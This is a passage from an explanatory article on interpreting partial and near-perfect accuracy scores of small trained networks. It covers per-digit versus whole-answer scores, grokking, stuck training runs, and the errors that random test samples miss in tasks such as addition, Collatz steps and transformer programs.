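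Their alternative starts from the vector that a transformer computes just before it chooses a token. In a real model this vector differs slightly from the one in an ideal model, and the wrong token appears if the difference is larger than some threshold. The same slightly wrong weights process every token, so errors at different tokens are related. Raju and Netrapalli therefore model only the largest error in each answer. They treat it as having $q$ independent random components, which represent the directions in which a wrong token could win, and assume that their typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, $c$. The whole-answer accuracy is then

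$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{\,q/(2rc^2)} t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt ,$$

where $\Gamma(q/2)$ is the value of the same integral with no upper limit and $r$ now measures the noise. For $q = 2$, this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

The formula predicts that accuracy stays close to 100 per cent for short tasks and then drops quickly. In the following example, both models give 60 per cent at length 50.

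| Length of task | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, $q = 2$ | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 97% | 77% |
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 20% | 36% |
| 200 | 6% | 13% |

A score of 60 per cent at one length is therefore compatible with very different results at half that length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and let all three reason before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, including decimal and binary addition, multiplication, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They fitted the two parameters separately for each model and task, and the formula matched the results well in almost all cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that this model used different methods for different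 lengths. The formula did fit when they gave the model a digit-by-digit procedure to follow, which supports their suspicion.

The data support the shape of the curve better than the proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli also tried a version in which errors along the context are unrelated, so their combined size grows with the square root of length, and it fitted equally well on average. They chose the other version because its values of $q$ are small enough to read as a number of plausible wrong tokens. Their scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers, so the formula can predict how many answers fail but not how many digits are wrong in those answers.

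Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors are largely independent, but their finding covers only one kind of error, so it need not contradict this model. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, excluded answers with other kinds of error, and counted how many close carries a network handled correctly before its first mistake. In a misalignment error, a single shift of one number makes most of the answer wrong. The same network can therefore make almost independent errors of one kind and tightly linked errors of another.

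Bie and colleagues counted the single-digit edits needed to correct each wrong answer for sums of 40 to 80 digits. For most models, the edit counts had two separate peaks. Close carry errors made up much of the peak at low counts, and misalignment errors made up much of the peak at high counts.

The two kinds of error affect a digit score very differently. Suppose two models each get 60 per cent of 50-digit sums right. If one model's failures each contain a single wrong digit, it gets about 99 per cent of digits right. If the other misaligns the numbers whenever it fails, only about one digit in ten is right in its wrong answers, and it gets about 64 per cent of digits right overall.

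### When some positions are right and others are not

Multiplication gives a real example of errors concentrated at certain positions. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It got about 81 per cent of digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers, even on its training examples. A network with 12 layers did no better.

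The loss at each position showed that the network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between. The units digit depends on only one product of two digits, whereas the thousands digit depends on four such products plus the carries from six others. In a test on 10,000 pairs of 12-digit numbers, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) similarly found that digits at both ends were right every time, while accuracy in the middle was much lower.

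Even so, the 81 per cent score for four-digit numbers is hard to interpret. If it covers only the eight digits of the product, and four of those are always right, the four middle digits must be right about 62 per cent of the time on average, far more often than by guessing. If those four digits were equally accurate and their errors independent, all four would be right in about 15 per cent of answers, not 1 per cent. The gap may arise because some middle digits are much less accurate than others, because their errors tend to fall in different answers, or because the score includes easier symbols. Reporting the accuracy at each position would distinguish these cases.

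The network was large enough for the task. The same two-layer design reached 99 per cent accuracy when Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running sum at each position.

The positions a network has solved may not be the ones a person would work out first. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, although carries pass from the units towards the thousands. Before a network learned a digit, it got that digit wrong about 90 per cent of the time, as a random guess would. A network that has learned two of the four digits and is at chance on the others would therefore get about 55 per cent of digits right.

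When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the network failed to learn the lower digits too. So a position may score at guessing level because the network can't learn it until it has learned another position.

A high digit score can also hide answers that make no sense as a whole. On a sorting task, some of these transformers swapped the last digits of two numbers in the list, producing numbers that were not in the input. In a list of four four-digit numbers, this error leaves 14 of 16 digits right, or 87.5 per cent, but makes two of the four numbers wrong.

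### When some inputs are solved and others are not

Partial scores correspond most clearly to solved inputs in a task based on the Collatz sequence, where an even number $n$ becomes $n/2$ and an odd number becomes $(3n+1)/2$. A "long step" starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule $k$ times until the result is even, then halves it $k'$ times until it is odd again. For example, 13 becomes 20, then 10, then 5, so $k = 1$, $k' = 2$ and the answer is 5.

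Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained 56 transformers to predict the result of a long step for odd numbers up to a trillion. Each transformer read and wrote numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. Final accuracy ranged from 25 to 99.7 per cent, but many transformers finished close to one of a few shared levels, and they passed through these levels during training.

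The levels correspond to classes of inputs with particular values of $k$ and $k'$. Each pair of values occurs in $1/2^{k+k'}$ of odd numbers.

| Solved pairs $(k, k')$ | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% |
| The above and (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| The above, (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.25% |
| The above, (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% |

Each pair also corresponds to a particular binary ending of the input. For instance, numbers that end in 001 have $k = k' = 1$. With fine enough classes, the networks got more than 95 per cent of inputs right in a solved class and less than 1 per cent elsewhere. One network, which used base 43, scored 59.4 per cent, which equals the 56.25 per cent level plus one more class with a share of 1/32. But Charton and Narayanan don't identify which inputs made the difference, and the network could also have been partway through learning a larger class.

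Comparing two networks can detect solved classes without knowing them in advance. The base-15 and base-17 networks, which each scored about 82 per cent, were both right on 80,997 of 100,000 test inputs and both wrong on 16,955. They therefore both succeeded or both failed on 98 per cent of inputs. If each had failed on a random 18 per cent of inputs, that figure would have been only about 70 per cent.

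The wrong answers also followed a rule. In most of the odd bases, roughly 70 per cent of the wrong answers were exactly the correct answer multiplied by a power of two, because the network had halved too few times. The base-11 network had learned only cases with $k' = 1$, so the usual error for 13 would be 10 instead of 5. The base-27 network scored 71 per cent, but 93 per cent of its answers were either correct or wrong only by a factor of a power of two. Its accuracy therefore understates how much of the calculation it had learned, though someone who needs the exact answer would still get it only 71 per cent of the time.

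Language models can also solve some classes of ordinary addition problems and fail on others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested versions of Mistral and Gemma on five sets of 100 three-digit sums, each with a different pattern of carries. These models write the hundreds digit first, so they must predict whether a carry will reach it. They tended to be right only when the tens digits alone determined the carry. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit also depends on the units. Only a tenth of sums with random digits are like this. A model with no reliable way to handle these sums could therefore score high on a random test set and low on one made up of them.

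### What to report beside a partial score

A partial score should come with the scores, on the same test inputs, of the best constant answer and of any simple rule that ignores part of the problem, such as addition without carries. If one outcome is much more common, accuracy on each outcome is also useful. In the Game of Life, predicting that every cell is dead is 86 per cent accurate overall, but it gets 100 per cent of dead cells right and no live ones, an average of 50 per cent over the two outcomes.

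Comparing the accuracy at each position with whole-answer accuracy shows whether errors cluster in the same answers. If errors at different positions were independent, the share of fully correct answers would equal the product of the position accuracies. A much higher share means that errors tend to occur in the same answers, as in the carry-free adder, while a much lower one means they tend to occur in different answers.

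The score also depends on how the network produces its outputs during the test. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, then changed the format or length of the numbers. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning inputs unlike those in training.) When each number in the same sums had an extra leading zero, one design got 35.7 per cent of tokens right but no whole answers. The test also made each token easier to predict by supplying the correct earlier digits. A network that writes the whole answer itself has to continue from its own mistakes.

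Conditional accuracy can locate a fault more precisely. For three-digit sums that carry into the thousands, Shintani compared a control network with one trained on extra examples that linked the upper digits of an answer to the right lower digits. The control got the whole answer right 39.0 per cent of the time, and the other network 58.5 per cent. When the top two digits were right, these figures were 50.0 and 75.1 per cent. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that both networks got the top two digits right about 78 per cent of the time, so the improvement came almost entirely from the lower digits. The division is approximate because the figures are averages over five seeds.

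An accuracy score also needs a description of how the test inputs were chosen. Shintani showed that when a random fifth of two-digit sums is held out of training, a table of the 200 possible column sums (two digits plus any incoming carry) is enough to solve them. The same method got nothing right when the held-out sums required long chains of carries. Separate accuracy scores for each kind of input are therefore more informative than one average over random inputs. Inputs can naturally be grouped by the number of carries in addition, by the binary ending in the Collatz task, and by the 18 combinations of cell state and number of live neighbours in the Game of Life.

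When nobody knows which groups of inputs matter, researchers can train networks from several random seeds, test them on the same inputs, and report how often they fail on the same ones. A large overlap suggests that the networks share a gap in what they learned or that some inputs are harder than others. Researchers can then look for a pattern in the shared failures.

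## Will a run stuck at a partial score get there with more training?

It may, but a flat accuracy curve doesn't show whether it will. Two runs can stay at the same score for thousands of updates while one moves steadily towards the rule and the other has stopped learning anything useful. Researchers have found measurements that tell such runs apart on particular tasks, but none that works on every task.

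### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parity with 10 to 30 input bits, two to four of them relevant, using new random examples at every update. With almost every design, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for most of the run and then rose quickly to 100 per cent. When each update used at least 16 examples, even ReLU networks of the minimum width learned the rule in at least 5 of 25 trials at the best learning rate.

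During the flat stretch, the weights on the relevant bits grow. The signal that drives them is weak, as the parity lower bound implies, but it points the same way at every update. Barak and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for a simplified network, which divides the inputs into $k$ groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every group and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient leaves the irrelevant weights alone and increases each relevant weight $w$ at the rate

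$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}, \qquad\text{so for } k = 3, \quad w(t) = \frac{1}{1-t} .$$

The larger $w$ becomes, the faster it grows. Accuracy hardly changes until $w$ is large enough to outweigh the irrelevant bits in its group. The following figures are calculated from this equation for three groups of 101 bits.

| Time $t$ | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
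| 0.67 | 3 | 50.7% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.91 | 11 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 21 | 95% |
| 0.97 | 31 | 99.7% |

By $t = 0.67$ the weight has tripled, but accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. With larger groups, the flat stretch takes up even more of the run. Barak and colleagues prove that for groups of $n'$ bits, the fraction of the run that remains after accuracy reaches 51 per cent is at most about $(n')^{1-k/2}$, ignoring constant factors.

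Alternatively, training might wander at random until it happens on the right bits. If so, about 1 per cent of runs would succeed within the first 1.5 per cent of the median time, or 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no such early successes. They also found that once networks were very wide, adding width no longer made them learn faster, whereas a random search would keep speeding up with more parallel attempts.

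### Runs that have stopped learning

Some of the Game of Life networks trained by Springer and Kenyon ended up predicting that every cell would be dead, which is about 86 per cent accurate on their boards. A network of this design can get stuck at this prediction if the ReLUs just before the last layer output zero for every window. No gradient then passes back through them, so the filters that should count neighbours stop changing, however many more boards the network is trained on.

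Springer and Kenyon don't identify the cause, and dead ReLUs can't be the whole explanation. Even with dead ReLUs, the bias in the last layer would still receive a gradient, and training it could lower the loss to about 0.41. The loss of these networks was well over 1. Training software often clips probabilities that are very close to 0 or 1, and this may have removed the remaining gradient.

A network can also be too small to go any further. Barak and colleagues included networks with one or two ReLU units in a test on three-bit parity, which needs three units. They counted these networks as successful at 55 per cent accuracy because networks that small could never reach 100 per cent.

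Other runs may count as failures only because training stopped too soon. Springer and Kenyon trained every network on a million boards. Among networks with eight times the minimum number of filters, those that succeeded took much longer when they had to predict more steps. Some networks that failed on longer predictions may therefore have needed more training, but Springer and Kenyon did not train them further.

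### Delayed generalisation

Training accuracy can reach 100 per cent long before a network has learned the rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets, including modular arithmetic. Some networks fitted every training example while scoring no better than chance on unseen examples, and reached perfect accuracy on the unseen examples only much later. This delayed generalisation, now widely known as grokking, took more training when the training set was smaller. Barak and colleagues also saw it on parity when they limited the number of examples.

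One current explanation is that training quickly fits the examples through many irrelevant features and only slowly strengthens the relevant one. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to show this exactly. Each input has one weak feature of size $\varepsilon$ that always matches the answer, and $d$ random features that have nothing to do with it. Let $\theta$ measure how much the network relies on the relevant feature. With $n$ examples, more than $d$, and weight decay $\lambda$, it grows approximately as

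$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\left(1-\tfrac{d}{n}\right)\theta\,(1-\beta-\theta), \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon\,(1-d/n)} .$$

$\theta$ grows slowly at first because it starts small and grows at a rate proportional to its size. It levels off at $1-\beta$, or shrinks to zero if $\beta$ is 1 or more.

Suppose there are 400 examples, 360 irrelevant features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The irrelevant features alone can fit more than 99 per cent of the training answers but are useless on new inputs. To get 95 per cent of new inputs right, $\theta$ must reach about 0.83. With a weight decay of 0.0001, $\beta$ is 0.1, so $\theta$ rises towards 0.9 and the network succeeds. With a weight decay of 0.001, $\beta$ is 1 and $\theta$ never reaches 0.83. Both networks have nearly perfect training accuracy early on. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations, the network failed at a weight decay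 of 0.001, as predicted, and succeeded at lower values.

Too little data can also make the delay permanent. If irrelevant features outnumber the examples, the network can use them to fit the training answers completely, which leaves no error to strengthen the relevant feature. Test accuracy then ends at 50 per cent.

In this model, weight decay is unnecessary and lengthens the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the opposite effect in 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parity, where the delay was inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate. It attributes the delay to the network first memorising the examples with large weights, after which weight decay gradually moves it to a solution with smaller ones. The two accounts describe different situations. In the simple model, the irrelevant features can't quite fit every answer, so the remaining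 error drives learning. A network that has memorised its examples completely may need weight decay to keep changing.

Neither account is a reason to expect late success in general. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that delayed generalisation occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. As of that paper, attempts to produce the standard form of delayed generalisation in realistic settings had failed.

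### Learning an answer in pieces

Accuracy can also stop rising because a network has learned some parts of the answer and can't yet learn the rest. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers, using a million sums. The networks learned the highest digits first. When they wrote answers in the normal order, they learned the tens digit after about 25,000 steps and the units digit after about 40,000.

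Between those points, a network has learned three digits and gets the fourth right only by chance, so it gets about 77.5 per cent of digits and 10 per cent of whole answers right. It learns the complete rule after about 15,000 more steps. But when Zhao and colleagues used two other common methods of encoding positions, with answers in reverse order, the networks learned the top three digits and still had not learned the units digit after more than two million steps. These networks would have had about the same score, so you could not tell from the score alone which run would soon finish.

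Zhao and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the digits with the clearest statistical links to single input digits. The thousands digit of the answer is likely to be higher if any of the four numbers starts with a high digit. The units digit resembles parity, since knowing three of the four input units digits reveals nothing about it. Partial clues appear once the network has some information about carries. For example, if two digits add up without a carry, the result is at least as large as either.

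When the thousands digits in the training answers were random, the networks failed to learn the lower digits. To rule out the randomness as the cause, Zhao and colleagues kept all the answers correct but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The networks still got the three lower digits wrong about 90 per cent of the time throughout 800,000 steps. The lack of training on the thousands digit therefore seems to keep the networks from learning the others, though this doesn't prove that they use carries in the proposed way.

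More training sometimes gets a network past the block. With answers in the normal order and a random hundreds digit in the training data, the networks still learned the tens digit after about 125,000 steps and the units digit after about 200,000. At 100,000 steps, these slow runs would have looked stuck.

Accuracy can even fall before it improves. Networks learning to compare two four-digit numbers began making more errors after about 200 steps on pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, apparently because they were learning when to answer "equal". These errors later fell. But a drop isn't always temporary. Some of the transformer programs that Lee and colleagues trained lost accuracy late in training.

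### When an average describes no run

When six of ten runs are perfect and four score 0, the 60 per cent average is better understood as an estimate of the chance that a new seed will succeed. With only ten runs, the 95 per cent interval for that chance is about 26 to 88 per cent. If the true figure is 60 per cent, three new seeds have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one perfect network. If all ten runs had instead scored 60 per cent, three new seeds would probably also score about 60 per cent.

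In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues found both patterns on one task. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fit two rules, the correct grammatical one and a simpler one based on word order. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, so a network would score 100 per cent if it always used the correct rule and 0 if it always used the other.

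After 600,000 training steps, with 80 seeds at each size, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. If 70 per cent of the six-layer networks had scored 100 and the rest 0, the two sizes would have had the same average for different reasons.

A six-layer network at 0 per cent has learned a consistent rule that already fits the training questions, so more training on them is unlikely to help. A different seed might help, or examples on which that rule and the correct one give different answers. Zhao and colleagues trained every network until it had converged on the lengths in its training data, so the failures they found on long addition weren't simply a result of unfinished training either. Convergence doesn't rule out later success, though, because networks sometimes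 begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

An average score taken partway through training can also mix runs that have already learned a skill with runs that will learn it later. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. An average over seeds can therefore rise gradually even if every run improves in a single jump.

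### Signals that separate slow runs from stuck ones

The loss is the easiest signal to check, but its usefulness depends on the task. In the Game of Life, it fell below 0.01 in networks that had learned the rule and stayed well over 1 in those that predicted only dead cells. On parity, the loss stays as flat as the accuracy. Xu (2026) similarly argues in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that once a network has memorised its training data, neither loss nor accuracy shows whether it is about to generalise or never will.

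Loss on the specific skill can still show differences between runs that accuracy misses. When the *Random Scaling* study retrained a language model on text that was 5 per cent exam questions, most of the 80 runs scored close to zero on the exam, but their losses on the questions fell into separate groups. The overall training losses formed one smooth distribution, without these groups.

Weight measurements detected hidden progress well in one parity study and poorly in another. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew throughout the flat stretch and distinguished a network that was learning parity from one trained on noise. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tried similar measures on a network that had to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both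 even or both odd). It was trained on only 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. In the four runs they examined, the total movement of the weights levelled off early. The part of the output that followed the correct rule began to improve test loss only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the full network did.

The difference in data probably explains much of this disagreement. Barak and colleagues used new examples at every update in their main experiments, so the network had nothing to memorise. Lin and Wang reused a small training set, and memorising it also changes the weights. The overall size of the weights gave no better warning, since it stayed within about 4 per cent of the value it had when the network first fitted the training data.

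Xu reports an earlier signal on modular arithmetic. The curvature of the loss, in directions at right angles to the weights' path, increased by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. Artificially increasing the curvature did not speed up learning, so the increase may be a symptom of progress rather than its cause.

Lin and Wang got the longest warning of generalisation by temporarily changing a network's weight decay. They copied the network at many points during the flat stretch, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay by 1 to 5 per cent for 500 epochs, then restored the original value and continued training. For copies made early in the stretch, the size of the change had no consistent relation to when the copy generalised. For later copies, larger increases brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it. This pattern appeared about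 4,000 epochs before the original network reached 90 per cent test accuracy.

This method has a serious weakness as a forecast, because the pattern becomes visible only after the copies have generalised. Lin and Wang also applied it only to runs that eventually succeeded, so they did not show that the pattern is absent from runs that never succeed. Some copies failed to reach 95 per cent by epoch 40,000, although the originals had done so within 10,000. A small disturbance can therefore make a successful run much slower or leave it stuck.

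When answers have several parts, accuracy at each position is an easier signal to measure. It shows a network learning one digit after another while whole-answer accuracy remains low. The numerical size of the errors gives further detail. In the *Shattered Compositionality* experiments, wrong answers were often off by hundreds after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, but mostly by less than 20 after about 60,000. We can't use either measure to predict whether the network will ever learn the last digit, and parity has only one output, so there are no partial results to inspect.

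Without a reliable sign of whether a stuck run will succeed, one can either keep training it or restart with a new seed. In Lin and Wang's initial pool, 177 of 1,000 runs had at least 95 per cent test accuracy after 10,000 epochs. Restarting at that limit would take about 5.6 runs, or 56,000 epochs, per success on average. Continuing a failed run would take fewer epochs only if such runs usually succeeded within another 56,000, which Lin and Wang did not measure. For parity, Barak and colleagues found that the time to success depends mainly on the starting weights and that a few runs take far longer than usual. A run well past the typical time may still succeed, but a new seed will often succeed sooner.

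## How can a network score near one hundred percent and still be wrong?

A test score weights each kind of input by how often it appears in the test. A network that is wrong only on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 still scores 99.99 per cent, and it will probably score 100 on a few thousand random inputs. A score can also mislead because it counts single outputs instead of whole answers, or because it comes from an earlier version of the network than the one in use. Lee and colleagues found all of these problems in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*. They converted their trained networks into readable code, so they could trace individual errors to their causes. Testing on new examples exposed small XOR-detection networks that had fitted their training data with the wrong rule, but it can miss the errors described below.

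### Networks that turn into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced this kind of network in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). An ordinary transformer mixes all its intermediate results in one long vector per position, which makes it hard to tell what any part computes. In a transformer program, each result is a separate named variable with a limited set of values. Each part of the network reads a few of these variables and writes a new one.

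Some attention heads use a matching rule to find a position, such as "the nearest position with the same symbol", and copy a value from it. Others count the matches, so a head with the rule "same symbol" counts how often a symbol occurs. Lookup tables convert a pair of variables into a new one. Finally, every variable raises or lowers the score of each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total.

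Gradient descent can't pick one variable out of several, because a choice between separate options has no slope to follow. Instead, the network uses a weighted mixture of the options during training. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how even the mixture is. An option with a learned score of $z$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{z/\tau}$, if we ignore the random noise the method adds. For two options with scores of 1 and 0.8, the weights are 52 and 48 per cent at the starting temperature of 3. At the final temperature of 0.01, the first option has practically all the weight. After training, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice and convert the result into Python.

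Friedman and colleagues trained such programs on seven small tasks, including counting, sorting and reversing a sequence. Their best programs got more than 99 per cent of tokens right on five of the seven. The researchers did not report how often a whole answer was right.

### Right digits in wrong answers

Lee and colleagues repeated the seven tasks, included two forms of addition, and also scored whole answers. For each task they trained networks of 48 sizes with five seeds per size, for a total of 2,160 networks. The networks had 1 to 4 layers, with 2 to 16 attention heads and 2 to 8 lookup tables in each layer.

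The following table gives the best network for each task. The last two columns show the best results after the training was changed, mostly by adding examples of rare cases.

| Task | Per-output accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy | Whole-answer accuracy after changes | Errors found after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100% | 100% | 100% | none in 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | none in 19,530 inputs |
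| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% | no change | yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | no change | yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | yes |
| Equal counts | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | none up to seven symbols |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | yes |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | yes |

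In the equal-counts task, the network must output, for each position, how many different symbols occur as often as the symbol there. In the ranking task, it must list the distinct symbols in order of frequency, with tied symbols in order of first appearance.

The gap between token and sequence scores is widest for addition, even though the numbers had only one or two digits. This is partly because both scores also counted the filler symbols in unused answer positions. Filler is easy to get right, and it raises the average token score much more than the share of fully correct answers. These figures are also for the best network. In one set of baseline adders, three of the five seeds produced no fully correct answers.

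Addition improved most when Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of each length appeared in training. Whole-answer accuracy rose from 2.73 to 58.48 per cent. They also increased the requested number of examples from 20,000 to 50,000, so the new mix of lengths may not explain the whole gain. Further changes raised accuracy to 76.30 per cent, but the network still gave 31 for 19 + 22, the result of dropping the carry.

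### A counting program with no label for seven

The best counting program in the study had a perfect score on its test sample, but it answered six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. Lee and colleagues found the error with a logic solver.

The code showed why the program failed. One attention head compares each 4 with every other symbol and adds up the matches, which gives the correct count of seven. The last step then scores only the answers 1 to 6, a list taken from the training data, where no symbol occurred seven times. The program can never output 7, so it must also fail on seven copies of any of the other five symbols.

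Such a gap in the training data is quite likely. Only six of the 335,922 possible sequences of one to seven symbols contain seven copies of one symbol. In the ranking task, which uses the same sequences, a request for 20,000 examples left 16,200 for training. If those were drawn uniformly at random from all the sequences, the chance of missing all six would be about 75 per cent.

Lee and colleagues next tested another network of the same size, with a different seed, on every possible input. It failed on 42. Six were the sequences of seven identical symbols. The other 36 were among the 216 sequences in which a symbol occurs exactly six times. The correct answer for those, 6, was on the list, so the missing label explains only some of the errors. The network had also seen too few large counts to score them properly.

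To fix both faults, they retrained the whole network on data in which 45 per cent of the examples came from a separate generator. Most of those examples repeated a single symbol, and in the rest one symbol filled at least half of the positions. With each of the five seeds, the retrained network got all 335,922 sequences right.

This is the strongest kind of evidence we can have for a trained network, but it covers only sequences of up to seven symbols. With eight copies of a symbol, the answer would again be missing from the list.

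### Repairs that did not carry over

Lee and colleagues also added examples with many repeated symbols to the training data for sorting, as they had for counting, but this made sorting worse overall. Five ordinary sorting networks had failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs, with an average of 11. One of the original programs, given six 3s, returned a 1 and five 3s. With the added examples, all five networks sorted sequences of six identical symbols correctly, but the average number of failures rose to 48. With smaller amounts of the same examples, the average was even higher, at 101 and 230.

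The researchers suspected that the repeated examples had crowded out other training inputs. They tried a new mixture that kept a full set of ordinary examples. One network trained on it had no failures, while another trained with a different seed failed on 68 inputs. The one success came out of about 30 attempts, but that network is still correct on the whole domain, because an exhaustive check doesn't become less reliable when researchers repeat it on many candidates. If they had tested only a sample of inputs, the best of 30 scores would be partly luck.

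In the ranking task, the errors came from how the program used its counts. For the sequence 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1, even though it had correctly counted four 4s. Before that count was included in the scores for the second position, the correct answer, 3, led 4 by 15.89 to 15.80. The count then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. After retraining on more sequences with ties, the best program answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had lowered the score of the right answer.

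Lee and colleagues used the bracket tasks to test whether more layers would help. The input is a string of 15 brackets, and at every position the network must classify the string so far as balanced, incomplete or invalid. They had hand-written a correct six-layer program, but their trained networks had at most four layers, so they trained six-layer networks with five seeds. With one type of bracket, these got between 90.15 and 97.55 per cent of whole answers right, below the 98.60 per cent of the best smaller network. With two types, the best of the five reached 96.50 per cent, compared with 95.75 per cent before. The difference is 15 of the 2,000 test strings, which could be chance.

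The comparison is unfair to the six-layer networks, since the smaller ones were the best of 240 runs per task. Still, none of the larger networks solved either task, although a correct program with six layers exists. One of the two-bracket programs labelled a string invalid and then, one bracket later, labelled it incomplete. An invalid string stays invalid whatever brackets follow, so the program had not learned a basic part of the rule, even though it got more than 95 per cent of test strings completely right.

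### Accuracy lost in the change to discrete choices

A high score measured during training also may not hold for the program extracted from the network, or for the network after more training. After 71 passes through the data, one adder got 90.50 per cent of whole answers right while its choices were still mixtures. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from the network at that point, and it got only 14.16 per cent of sums right. When they continued training to 500 passes as the temperature fell, accuracy dropped to 56.12 per cent.

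The likely reason is that later parts of the network had come to depend on the mixtures. If an attention head reads 60 per cent of one variable and 40 per cent of another, the parts after it can use information from both. Once the head is limited to one variable, they lose the information from the other. Gradual cooling gives the rest of the network time to adjust, but the results suggest it often adjusts only partly.

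On the equal-counts task, all five seeds scored above 99.89 per cent while their choices were soft. After conversion to final programs, they scored 32.01, 77.28, 92.10, 96.90 and 100 per cent. Judged by the soft scores alone, training succeeded every time, but only one of the five final programs was perfect. This problem is specific to networks that undergo such a conversion, but the remedy, testing the version that people will use, applies generally.

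### What a random sample can miss

If a network is wrong on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $N$ random inputs reveal no error is

$$(1-p)^N .$$

For the sibling counting network, $p$ is 42 in 335,922, or about one in 8,000. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 test cases for the bracket tasks. By a calculation not in their paper, a test of that size on the counting network, drawn uniformly at random from all possible sequences, would show no errors about 78 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error would require about 24,000 sequences, and at that point it is simpler to run all 335,922.

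The same formula shows what a perfect test result proves. If $p$ were larger than about $3/N$, a test of $N$ inputs would show at least one error 95 per cent of the time, because $(1-3/N)^N$ is close to $e^{-3}$, or 5 per cent. No errors in 2,000 sequences therefore bounds the error rate at only about 0.15 per cent. In the counting task, that leaves room for about 500 wrong inputs. (The two-sided intervals used earlier for success rates give $3.7/N$ instead of $3/N$.)

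This bound holds only if the test inputs are independent of the training data and of the choice of network. If researchers train 240 networks and keep the one with the best test score, they favour networks whose errors happen to lie outside the test sample. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If users mostly enter round numbers or repeated symbols, an error that is rare in the test may be common for them.

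### Long carries

In addition, the rare inputs are those with long carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to at least 10 and produce a carry, and 10 add up to exactly 9 and pass on a carry from the right. In a sum of random decimal digits, the probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least $k$ more is therefore

$$0.45 \times 0.1^k .$$

A ten-digit sum has $10-k$ columns where such a carry could start. The table shows how many of these carries to expect in a test of 10,000 random sums, the size of AdderBoard's.

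| Further columns the carry passes through | Probability from a given column | Expected number in 10,000 ten-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4,050 |
| 3 | 0.045% | 32 |
| 5 | 0.00045% | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.0000045% | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.000000045% | 0.000005 |

A network that loses every carry after five columns would very probably get a perfect score on the random part of this test, so only the chosen edge cases could reveal the error.

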